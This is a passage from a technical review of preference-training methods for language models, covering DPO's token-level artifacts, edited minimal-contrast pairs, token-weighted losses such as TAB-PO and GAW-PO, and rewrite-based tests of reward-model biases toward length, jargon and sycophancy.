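Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, looked at what a model learns from a similar contrast. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on pairs in which every chosen response came from Gemma-2-9B-IT and every rejected one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. They counted five emoji among the ten tokens whose frequency in the model's answers had increased most, and most of the others were symbols for bold text and bullet points. At least one of the five "emoji" is actually the code for a line break, which is also formatting. Several of the ten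 tokens were also much more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's.

In a second test, people wrote the chosen solutions to school mathematics problems and LLaMA-2 wrote the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. Like the human solutions, its answers contained more digits, but often in repetitive, nonsensical calculations. This is clearly a token-level artifact, though the pairs were far from identical.

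A formula that Pan and colleagues derive suggests why small differences in style can grow so much. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

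Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio to the tenth power, so an answer that is 1.5 times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones has its weight multiplied by about 58. Training normally stops well before this optimum, but the formula applies equally to emoji and to correctness.

CLAIR reduces such differences without removing them. GPT-4 Turbo edits every chosen response and no rejected one, so its habits always appear in the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that log-probabilities changed in very similar ways during training on CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, so tracking them would not show which dataset taught something useful.

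The comparison with on-policy pairs is weaker evidence that minimal contrast helps. CLAIR's pairs are only four points higher in Jaccard similarity, and its chosen responses also contain a stronger model's improvements, which seem a likelier reason for its lead. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of revision is unknown and suggest testing increasingly heavy revisions of the same answers.

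They also trained on the chosen and rejected responses as separate examples instead of as pairs, which is possible because APO-zero's loss is a sum of one term per response. For CLAIR, the average change on the June questions fell from +2.93 to −1.49. One explanation is that the gradients of shared text no longer cancel within a step. But for the on-policy pairs, which overlap almost as much, the average rose from +0.02 to +1.31, so lost cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

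The benchmark scores also don't show which of the reviser's changes Llama learned. Training on CLAIR pairs lengthened its answers by 520 characters under APO-zero and 966 under DPO, while on-policy pairs lengthened them by 484 and 341. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from one set of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Revised answers to general prompts are unlikely to have taught Llama much trivia, so it may have become better at stating what it already knew. Training separately on the factual corrections and on the style changes would help show which of them Llama learned.

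Huang and Goyal tried a more direct measurement on other datasets. They had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between two responses, then counted how many were improvements in a relevant quality such as correctness or helpfulness. When LLaMA-2 was trained on pairs of its own answers, such improvements made up 41.8% of the differences within the training pairs, but only 29.8% of the differences between its answers before and after training. For the Gemma and Mistral pairs with fixed labels, the corresponding figures were 36.3% and 18.8%.

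### Close by editing, or close by chance

Researchers disagree about how large the contrast between paired responses should be. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, note that some methods maximize the quality gap while others aim for minimal differences. One could test this by sorting existing pairs by edit distance and training on each group, but pairs can be close for different reasons.

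Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this test with and without editing. Their method, BMC, starts from an ordinary preference pair. GPT-4 rewrites only the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide, and the rewrite replaces the original chosen response. CLAIR's reviser has no better answer to work from. BMC also gives extra weight to the tokens that differ, but Jiang and colleagues tested the edited pairs with plain DPO as well.

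They split UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs into six equal groups by edit distance and trained Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for the four groups with the smallest edit distances. Before preference training, the win rate was 7.5%.

| Edit distance, original pairs | Win rate, original pairs | Edit distance, edited pairs | Win rate, edited pairs |
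|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 7.7% | 0.45 | 10.8% |
| 0.70 | 9.5% | 0.52 | 10.9% |
| 0.73 | 10.5% | 0.56 | 12.5% |
| 0.76 | 10.0% | 0.61 | 14.3% |

Training on the closest original pairs produced almost no improvement that this test could detect. The win rate was highest at moderate distances and fell again to 8.6% and 7.9% for the two most distant groups. Yet the edited versions of the closest pairs were even closer and did better than any group of original pairs. Two independent answers that happen to be alike may well be about equally good, but an editor told to fix what is wrong can create a difference in quality while leaving most of the text alone.

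Shared text alone isn't enough to make pairs better for training. Jiang and colleagues also made pairs with a shared prefix by having the model continue from the beginning of the chosen response and using the result as the rejected response. DPO did slightly worse with these pairs than with ordinary pairs on every benchmark.

With the full dataset and plain DPO, editing had these effects:

| Measure | Original pairs | Edited pairs |
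|---|---|---|
| Question answering, average of four tests | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (Llama-3-8B) | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected (Llama-3-8B) | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Arena-Hard (Llama-3-8B) | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Arena-Hard (Mistral-7B) | 13.6 | 15.9 |

Llama shows a clear gain on AlpacaEval only after the correction for length. Its answers became about a quarter shorter than with the original pairs, whereas CLAIR made answers longer, possibly because GPT-4 had a reference answer to follow in BMC but only a general instruction to be more engaging in CLAIR. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, editing helped Mistral and slightly hurt Llama.

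### Quality difference per unit of distance

Huang and Goyal combine the two sides of the dispute in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if the difference in quality between its responses is large relative to their distance.

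For the Danube pair, $e_\Delta = 1$ and the log-probabilities of −4.0 and −5.0 give $p_\Delta = 1$. Suppose the reward model scores the correct answer 2 points higher. The comparison below also includes made-up values for a rewording and for two independent long answers.

| Pair | $r_\Delta$ | $e_\Delta$ | $p_\Delta$ | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black Sea" over "Red Sea" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.127 |
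| "flows into" over "runs into" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Two independent long answers | 3 | 400 | 80 | 0.0009 |

The Danube pair scores highest by far, as it should. But the trivial rewording scores about ten times as high as the long pair, which has a much clearer difference in quality. A small distance can inflate the ratio, so the ratio is safer for comparing pairs of similar length than for comparing one-word edits with essays. It also depends on a reward model that scores the right answer higher.

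Across the datasets and three small models, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin, −0.51 for edit distance, and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. DCRM's correlation with improvement on MT-Bench was only 0.20.

Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to select pairs. For each prompt, they had five answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat itself. Before training, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.6%. The result depended on which two answers they paired:

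| Selection rule | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| Largest reward margin | 22.4% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.4% |
| Highest DCRM, leaving out edit distance | 24.0% |
| Smallest distance, ignoring reward | 14.8% |

Choosing the closest answers without regard to quality removed most of the benefit, which fits Jiang and colleagues' result for the closest original pairs. Considering distance didn't help here, perhaps because answers from the same model are already similar. It did help when the two responses had to come from different models. LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct then reached 24.5% with DCRM and 21.7% when Huang and Goyal selected pairs by reward margin from the same pool.

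### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

Preference pairs with a larger quality gap often also have a better chosen response, and Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They scored answers to UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model, built datasets that varied one factor at a time, and used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant. A wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. They measured the gap as a difference in reward, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of edit distance.

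BMC's results point the same way. In one variant, Jiang and colleagues left the chosen response alone and had GPT-4 write a worse version of it to serve as the rejected response. These pairs are edited too, but GPT-4 no longer improves the chosen side. The table compares both kinds of editing with the original pairs, using BMC's weighted loss throughout:

| Training pairs | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
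|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Chosen response made worse | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Rejected response improved | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

For question answering, most of the gain appeared whether GPT-4 wrote the chosen or the rejected response, so the closer contrast itself probably helped. On AlpacaEval, most of the gain appeared only when GPT-4 wrote the chosen response. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to language models being poor at imitating the subtle errors of a bad answer.

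In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' control, however, training on GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers made Llama worse, so quality can't be the only factor. Pan and colleagues took their responses from various models, so authorship was probably a less reliable clue to the label.

Pan and colleagues also point out that DPO has little to learn from when the distributions of chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same. That doesn't rule out near-identical pairs, because responses that differ by one word can still come from distributions that don't overlap, as when every chosen response says "Black" and every rejected one says "Red". Their formula assumes that the two responses are independent, but a revision depends on the response it revises.

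Won and colleagues derive how rejected responses should ideally be distributed. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the aim is to reach a target model $\pi^*$, the rejected ones should follow

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the reference model answers "Black" 60% of the time and "Red" 40%, and the target $\pi^*$ is 90% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$, 80% of the rejected answers should be "Red". With $\beta = 0.1$, only 44% should be, compared with 40% of the chosen answers, because a small $\beta$ amplifies the difference between chosen and rejected answers. By this account, no size of contrast is right in general. In practice, nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, and CLAIR reverses the setup by taking its rejected responses, rather than its chosen ones, from the reference model.

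The best way to train may also depend on the task. Won and colleagues compared DPO with a variant that raises the chosen response's log-probability while lowering the rejected one's or holding it steady. After training on each of two datasets of general instructions, the variant did worse than DPO on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, at every value of $\beta$ they tried. It did better on a group of eight question-answering benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and reasoning. A correction like the one in the Danube pair is closer to the question-answering tasks, where keeping the chosen answer's probability high seems to matter more.

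## Near-identical JSON records, and losses that weight individual tokens

Some language models read a text and list what it contains as a database record in JSON, a format of labels, quotation marks and brackets that other programs can process. One wrong label makes the record wrong, even if every other token is correct. *TAB-PO* describes how to train models for this task with minimal contrast pairs in which both responses are valid JSON.

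The researchers used two tasks. In SciERC, a public dataset of scientific texts, the model has to find technical terms, classify them and record how they relate. In PV-Miner, a private collection of messages between patients and their clinics, it has to quote passages and give each one a broad code and a narrower sub-code, such as "signoff" or "Appreciation/Gratitude".

The chosen response is the correct record. For the text "GraphParser improves parsing. GraphParser is effective", it lists GraphParser as a method and parsing as a task, and it has a link stating that GraphParser is used for parsing. The rejected response is the same record with an error:

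| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | "parsing" is a method |
| Missing record | The entry for "parsing" is gone |
| Extra record | "effective" has an entry as a metric |
| Wrong link | Parsing is used for GraphParser |

By the method's definition each pair differs in one such decision, although some of the paper's illustrations change two labels at once.

### Errors the model already makes

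A random wrong label would often be too easy to reject. The researchers therefore ran the model on held-out texts after ordinary supervised training and counted its confusions. They compared labels only where the passage that the model quoted roughly matched the correct one, meaning that one contained the other or their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.6. Let $C(\ell, \tilde\ell)$ be the number of times the model gave label $\tilde\ell$ when $\ell$ was correct, and $c(\ell)$ the total number of confusions for $\ell$. The probabilities of altering record $i$ and of replacing its label $\ell_i$ with $\tilde\ell$ are

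$$q(i) = \frac{c(\ell_i) + \epsilon}{\sum_j \big(c(\ell_j) + \epsilon\big)}, \qquad p(\tilde\ell \mid \ell_i) = \frac{C(\ell_i, \tilde\ell) + \epsilon}{\sum_{\ell'} \big(C(\ell_i, \ell') + \epsilon\big)}$$

where a small $\epsilon$ gives every label some chance.

One message in the paper reads "No worries! Thank you for letting me know. Best wishes", and its three passages have the sub-codes "connection", "Appreciation/Gratitude" and "signoff". Suppose the model confused these labels 2, 15 and 3 times respectively, and chose "signoff" in 12 of the 15 gratitude mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the procedure changes the gratitude label 75% of the time, and when it does, it substitutes "signoff" 80% of the time. Across the whole training set, about 60% of the pairs come from the model's confusions in this way, and the other 40% come from ambiguities that expert annotators had noticed.

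Sampling errors like this can introduce a token-level artifact. In the example, the model mistakes thanks for a signoff 12 times and makes the opposite mistake at most 3 times, so "signoff" is the wrong answer in most pairs that contrast the two. A model could fit those pairs by making "signoff" less likely after every passage. This might raise its score by correcting a real bias, but the model would be no better at telling thanks from farewells. Precision and recall for each label would reveal such a shift, but *TAB-PO* reports its results for all labels together.

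### Gradient dilution and preferred-token erosion

*TAB-PO* gives two reasons why plain DPO should do badly on such pairs. One is gradient dilution. The gradients from shared tokens after the first difference need not cancel, so part of the update goes to brackets, quotation marks and field names. Tokens that carry labels, quoted passages or links make up only 20.0% of the correct responses in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC.

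These shares probably overstate the problem, because supervised training makes formatting tokens nearly certain, and nearly certain tokens have small gradients. By the measure $2(1-p)$ that Dutulescu and colleagues use, a hundred brackets with probability 0.999 add up to 0.2, while a single label with probability 0.5 contributes 1.0. TAB-PO measured gradients during training and found that a visible part of the update in DPO and its variants went to formatting. But giving label, passage and link tokens more weight in TAB-PO's own preference loss raised scores by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. If dilution were the main obstacle, the gain would probably have been larger.

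The other reason is preferred-token erosion, which is likelihood displacement in a single token, such as a correct label. In the simplified analysis by Yuan and colleagues, it affects the shared tokens after the word that differs. In a JSON record, those tokens include correct labels for later passages. Training on a pair about the thanks in the message above could therefore lower the probability of the correct label for "Best wishes".

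### Protecting uncertain tokens

TAB-PO adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of correct tokens, but only where the model is unsure of them. Let $p_t$ be the current probability of the chosen response's token $t$, and let $g_t$ be 1 if $p_t$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\,(-\log p_t)}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}$$

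The reference configuration uses $\tau = 0.87$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If a response has four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.80, the gate selects the last two, which are below $\tau$. Their average negative log-probability is 0.37, so after multiplying by $\lambda$, the term adds 0.18 to the loss. Averaging over all four tokens would give 0.20 instead of 0.37, because the first two already have high probabilities and would dilute the average.

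The gate also selects uncertain tokens in the shared prefix, which DPO does not push. How hard the extra term pushes each token depends on how many it selects. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO starts by pushing each token of the chosen response with a weight of 0.25. The extra term adds another 0.25 to each selected token if it selects two, but only 0.05 if it selects ten. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows, while the extra term keeps pushing until a token reaches 0.87.

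A high threshold makes sense for records, where usually only one label is right. In prose, a good writer's next word is often one of many possibilities, so a large share of tokens would fall below 0.87 and the term would amount to ordinary imitation.

### Results on records

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers also used for their ablations. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of correct entries it found. Coreference means linking mentions of the same thing. DPOP is DPO with a penalty for likelihood displacement. TDPO and TI-DPO are token-level variants of DPO. TDPO constrains drift from the reference model at each token, and TI-DPO weights tokens by the size of a gradient.

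| Training | PV-Miner codes | PV-Miner sub-codes | SciERC relations | SciERC coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 75.1 | 69.6 | 38.7 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 74.8 | 70.7 | 39.6 | 31.0 |
| DPOP | 74.9 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 28.5 |
| TDPO | 72.6 | 70.1 | 40.9 | 29.6 |
| TI-DPO | 74.9 | 70.5 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| TAB-PO | 80.5 | 78.1 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| TAB-PO with $\tau = 0.25$ | 61.6 | 48.6 | 43.1 | 23.7 |

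The pattern was similar for the other five models, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. On average over all six models, DPO raised the relation score by 0.6 points and the coreference score by 1.5, and lowered the score for PV-Miner's codes by 0.6. TAB-PO raised the same three scores by 7.9, 10.1 and 4.5 points, and beat the best of the other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons.

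The ablations suggest that the extra term matters more than the choice of pairs. On PV-Miner, the reference configuration, trained on pairs with wrong labels, scored 78.1 on sub-codes. Training on pairs with a missing record gave 77.8, although those pairs contain no wrong label and so can't directly teach a model to tell two labels apart. The kind of error mattered a little more on SciERC, where relation scores ranged from 44.9 to 46.8. Taking the rejected responses from experts instead of from the model's confusions lowered the average score by 0.75 points on PV-Miner and 1.26 on SciERC.

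Changing the extra term's weight had effects of a similar size. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered scores by about one point on each task, and increasing it to 2 raised the sub-code score to 80.8.

The collapse at $\tau = 0.25$, where the sub-code score fell to 48.6, is harder to explain. A lower threshold selects fewer tokens, and with a threshold of zero the loss is just DPO, so the score should approach DPO's 70.7. Perhaps the term does harm when it pushes hard on a few very unlikely tokens. Or the DPO baseline may have had different settings or training data, since *TAB-PO* doesn't explicitly say that all methods used the same pairs.

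The most useful missing control is training with the extra term alone, without rejected responses. Every chosen response is a correct record, so the term amounts to more supervised training, concentrated on the hardest tokens. The researchers didn't try a longer supervised phase either. Using three rejected responses per input instead of one raised the sub-code score from 78.1 to 82.6, which is some evidence that rejected responses help. But this probably also gave the model more updates on the same correct records.

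### Comparing gradients token by token

The fields of a JSON record show which tokens are labels. Ordinary prose has no such markings, so methods for it have to estimate which tokens matter. In GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues do this by checking whether penalizing each rejected token would work against the chosen response.

For each token $t$ of the rejected response, they compute the gradient $g_t$ of its log-probability. They compare it with a direction that represents the chosen response:

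$$G_{\text{pair}} = \sum_i \frac{g_i^+}{2(1 - p_i^+)}$$

Here $g_i^+$ is the gradient for the chosen response's token $i$ and $p_i^+$ its probability. Without the division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. A second direction, $G_{\text{all}}$, is the average of $G_{\text{pair}}$ over the whole dataset, and stands for what chosen responses have in common. The token's alignment and weight are

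$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, G_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, G_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The loss is the same as for DPO, except that it multiplies each rejected token's change in log-probability by $w_t$. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1. A rejected token gets a small weight if its gradient points the same way as the chosen response's, because lowering the token's probability would then tend to lower the chosen response's too.

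The fraction inside $\sigma$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token is penalized, and the most heavily penalized one has at most 2.7 times the weight of the least.

For the Danube pair, one can work out the weights in a simplified model where each position has its own adjustable scores, which both responses share. Suppose "flows" is the least likely word of the prefix, with probability 0.2. "Black" has 0.5, "Red" 0.2 and a third word 0.3, and "Sea." has 0.92 after "Black" and 0.84 after "Red". At the other positions shown, the vocabulary has two tokens. Using only $G_{\text{pair}}$, the weights are:

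| Rejected token | Alignment $s_t$ | Weight $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| flows | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Red | −0.32 | 0.60 |
| Sea. | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The wrong word gets the largest weight, as intended. The weights also affect the shared prefix. Under DPO, the upward and downward pushes on "flows" cancel. GAW-PO leaves 73% of the upward push, so it partly trains the model to imitate the chosen response. This could counteract a fall in the prefix's probability, much like the supervised terms in other losses.

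Calculating a gradient over seven billion parameters for every token would take too much compute. Dutulescu and colleagues instead attached a small set of extra parameters to the model, used them only to measure alignment, and then trained the full model. They computed the token weights once, in about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

In three examples from the paper, the weights mostly look sensible. One rejected answer calls osmium tetroxide "strongly basic" and then adds "acidic" in brackets. Tokens for "acid" get a low weight where the word is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. In another example, the prompt asks for a JSON list and no other text, and the marker that opens a code block gets a high weight because it breaks that instruction.

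### How much the weights add

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, the supervised version of an open model, on about 209,000 preference pairs. These were the English, single-turn pairs of up to 2,048 tokens from the data that Olmo 3's developers had used for DPO. They tested the results on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering:

| Training | Average score |
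|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.86 |
| DPO | 41.02 |
| AAO | 40.52 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 |

GAW-PO scored highest on 8 of the 11 benchmarks. Its average lead over DPO was 0.97 points, most of which came from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (+4.4), and LiveCodeBench, a programming test (+3.4). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the model before preference training.

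GAW-PO's lead over DPO may not come from its token weights. GAW-PO trained with a learning rate of 0.00001, five times DPO's 0.000002. In a separate experiment that gave both methods the higher rate and varied $\beta$, they performed similarly when $\beta$ was large. The main comparison used $\beta = 0.1$, at the high end of the range tested.

The methods differed much more at small values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best around $\beta = 0.02$ and had lost almost all its performance at $\beta = 0.002$. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached its highest average at $\beta = 0.002$, above DPO's best.

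A lighter penalty on rejected responses could produce this stability even if the weights were on the wrong tokens. To check, the researchers trained two controls at $\beta = 0.002$. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average GAW-PO weight, and the other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
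| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |

The uniform control uses the same loss as Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift, with $f = 0.489$. The control avoided DPO's collapse, so most of the stability comes from the lighter penalty. Choosing the tokens by gradient added 2.1 points on average, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+. The training pairs weren't limited to small edits, so these results don't show how much the weights would help with minimal contrast pairs.

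### Other ways to find the important tokens

Researchers have proposed many token-level losses, which differ mainly in where they get their signal. The table includes methods from *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Described by | Source of the token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse masking | Yuan and colleagues | A mask learned during training, with a penalty for every token it keeps |
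| BMC | Jiang and colleagues | An alignment of the two responses by edit distance, and the model's own probabilities |
| TIS-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | The gap between the probabilities that two contrasting models give a token |
| AAO | Li and colleagues | How closely a token's embedding matches one in the other response |
| TBPO | Nguyen and colleagues | A comparison of the two tokens at each position |
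| Step-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | A person or a strong model that finds the first wrong step |

Sparse masking is a proposed design meant to keep only the few tokens that contribute most to the margin. Those tokens best separate chosen from rejected responses, but they aren't necessarily what makes a response better. For example, if every chosen answer contained an emoji, a mask could lower the loss by keeping the emoji.

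In each edited pair, BMC gives every token that differs between the two responses the weight $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $\delta$ is a cap that worked best around 3. All other tokens get a weight of 1. In the Danube pair, "Black" would get 3 and "Red" 4. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the same edited pairs with and without these weights, the weights raised the average score by 1.7 points on question answering and 0.5 points on mathematics. About two thirds of the gain on question answering came from one of the four tests.

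Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage tended to be improbable and the rest probable. Once a model has written the beginning of a wrong name, for example, the remaining letters are easy to predict. The team had originally expected that probable wrong tokens would need the strongest penalty, but because of this finding they give improbable tokens more weight in the rejected response too.

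AAO doesn't need edited pairs. Li and colleagues give each token a similarity score $S$, based on its closest match in the other response. Tokens with a high score get a weight of $(1-S)^2$, those with a low score get $1+S$, and those in between get 1. (As printed, the formula for $S$ gives every token a score of 1, so their code presumably normalizes the similarities differently.) With Llama-3.1-8B, AAO's win rate on Arena-Hard was 41.0%, compared with 26.0% for DPO and 25.4% for random weights. But AAO also adds a term that rewards the chosen response's log-probability, so the comparison with random weights doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of tokens. In Dutulescu and colleagues' experiment, which used fixed thresholds instead of learned ones, AAO did slightly worse than DPO.

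TBPO computes a separate preference loss at each position, so a large margin at one token can't make up for a poor one elsewhere. It compares the chosen response's token, given the words before it, with the rejected response's token at the same position. Because the preceding words may differ, Nguyen and colleagues include a correction for how good each response already is up to that point. On six general benchmarks, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.2 with DPO and 70.4 or 70.5 with TBPO, depending on how they estimated the correction.

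Step-DPO changes the pairs instead of the token weights. It contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same partial solution. The correct steps before the error become a shared prefix, so the loss no longer penalizes them. Building these pairs requires finding the error and generating new continuations.

### When no token is wrong by itself

These methods assume that one can trace the difference between a good and a bad response to particular tokens or steps. That is reasonable for the Danube pair and for a wrong label in a record, but applying it to the other errors in *TAB-PO* is less straightforward.

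Suppose the rejected record leaves out "Best wishes", the last entry for the message, and its other entries are all correct. The two records first differ where the rejected one has a closing bracket and the correct one has a comma, and *TAB-PO* classifies both as formatting. BMC's alignment would match that bracket with the one at the end of the correct record, so BMC would emphasize nothing in the rejected response. If the missing entry came from the middle of the list, everything after it would shift position, and TBPO would compare unrelated tokens from there on.

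Reversing a link causes a different problem because both responses contain the same words, as in "GraphParser is used for parsing" and "parsing is used for GraphParser". Each token has an exact match in the other response, so AAO's weighting formula would give every token a weight of zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. GAW-PO could still distinguish the two responses because its gradients depend on context.

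Some properties pose a more basic problem because there may be no small set of tokens responsible for them, even though one can still calculate a weight for every token. For example, whether a response is a refusal depends on its meaning as a whole, and a compliant answer can begin with the same polite sentence as a refusal.

Even perfect token weights wouldn't ensure that a model generalizes to new wording. A pair of one-word answers has only one position to weight, yet by Razin and colleagues' analysis with fixed representations, training an implicit reward model on "yes" over "no" doesn't change its preference between "certainly" and "nope". A token-weighted loss still adds up log-ratios for particular words. It might remove some side effects, such as a change in the probability of an irrelevant opening, which may have contributed to the 2% accuracy on reworded statements of agreement.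 Under the same analysis, removing them would bring accuracy back only to 50%.

A paraphrase test would settle this, but *TAB-PO*, Dutulescu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues don't report one, and the main experiments by Jiang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues don't include one. All five studies tested their models on new prompts, and most evaluated freely written answers, so the models did more than memorize their training pairs. But a higher average on general benchmarks doesn't show whether a model learned what any particular pair was meant to teach.

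Responses that are JSON records can't be reworded because each label has a fixed name. But *TAB-PO*'s prompts list the labels and explain how to tell similar ones apart, so one could rename "signoff" to "closing" in the prompt and run the trained model again. If training taught the model to distinguish thanks from farewells, it should also confuse them less often under the new name. If the model only learned to avoid the token "signoff", the confusion should return.

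## Rewrites that change one attribute of a response

Token weights help only if two responses differ in particular words, but flattery and vagueness are usually spread across a whole answer. To study such properties, researchers have a language model rewrite the answer with more or less of the property, then check how a reward model's score changes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewrites to vary, one at a time, five properties that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Each property had 100 questions. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to have more of the property, and then rewrote that version to have less. The two rewrites formed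 a test pair.

Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, scored the pairs. Three general language models also judged them. The human preference for each pair was the majority vote of three people. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required expert knowledge of language processing.

### Skew and miscalibration

For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the property and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $N$ pairs,

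$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Ideally, a model's skew matches the human skew, since people sometimes do prefer a longer answer or a list. But a model can match it and still disagree with people on individual pairs. If people prefer the longer answer in only the first four of ten pairs and a model prefers it in only the next four, both have a skew of 40%, but they disagree on eight pairs, so miscalibration is 80%.

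The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, while people did so in 33.7% and 20.9%. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred them about as often. Miscalibration, the rate at which models and people disagreed, was only 12.6% for structure but averaged 39.4% over the five properties and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. Independent choices at the jargon rates above would disagree 49% of the time, so the models' choices did not predict where people would prefer technical language. The language models acting as judges had a different weakness, choosing the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

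Some of the miscalibration comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues left out ties and three-way splits, then counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people voting at random would average 75%. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, but 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People seem to have agreed little about when a longer or more flattering answer was better, so on those pairs a model could hardly do better than always picking the version that won more often.

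The models may have learned some of these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

### Why the test pairs needed two rewrites

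A language model told to change one thing often changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review full of typos, which a reward model scored at −7.6. GPT-4o, asked to rewrite the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

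To solve this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the initial vowel, and the new version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so comparing them gives the expected effect of zero.

The same correction works when the property does affect the score. Suppose a reward model takes off 0.5 for flattery, and GPT-4o's tidier writing is worth 1.0:

| Version | Text | Score |
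|---|---|---|
| Original | it flows into the black sea | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, flattery added | Great question! The Danube flows into the Black Sea. | 2.5 |
| Second rewrite, flattery removed | The Danube flows into the Black Sea. | 3.0 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives +0.5, as if the model liked flattery. Comparing the two rewrites gives −0.5, which is correct.

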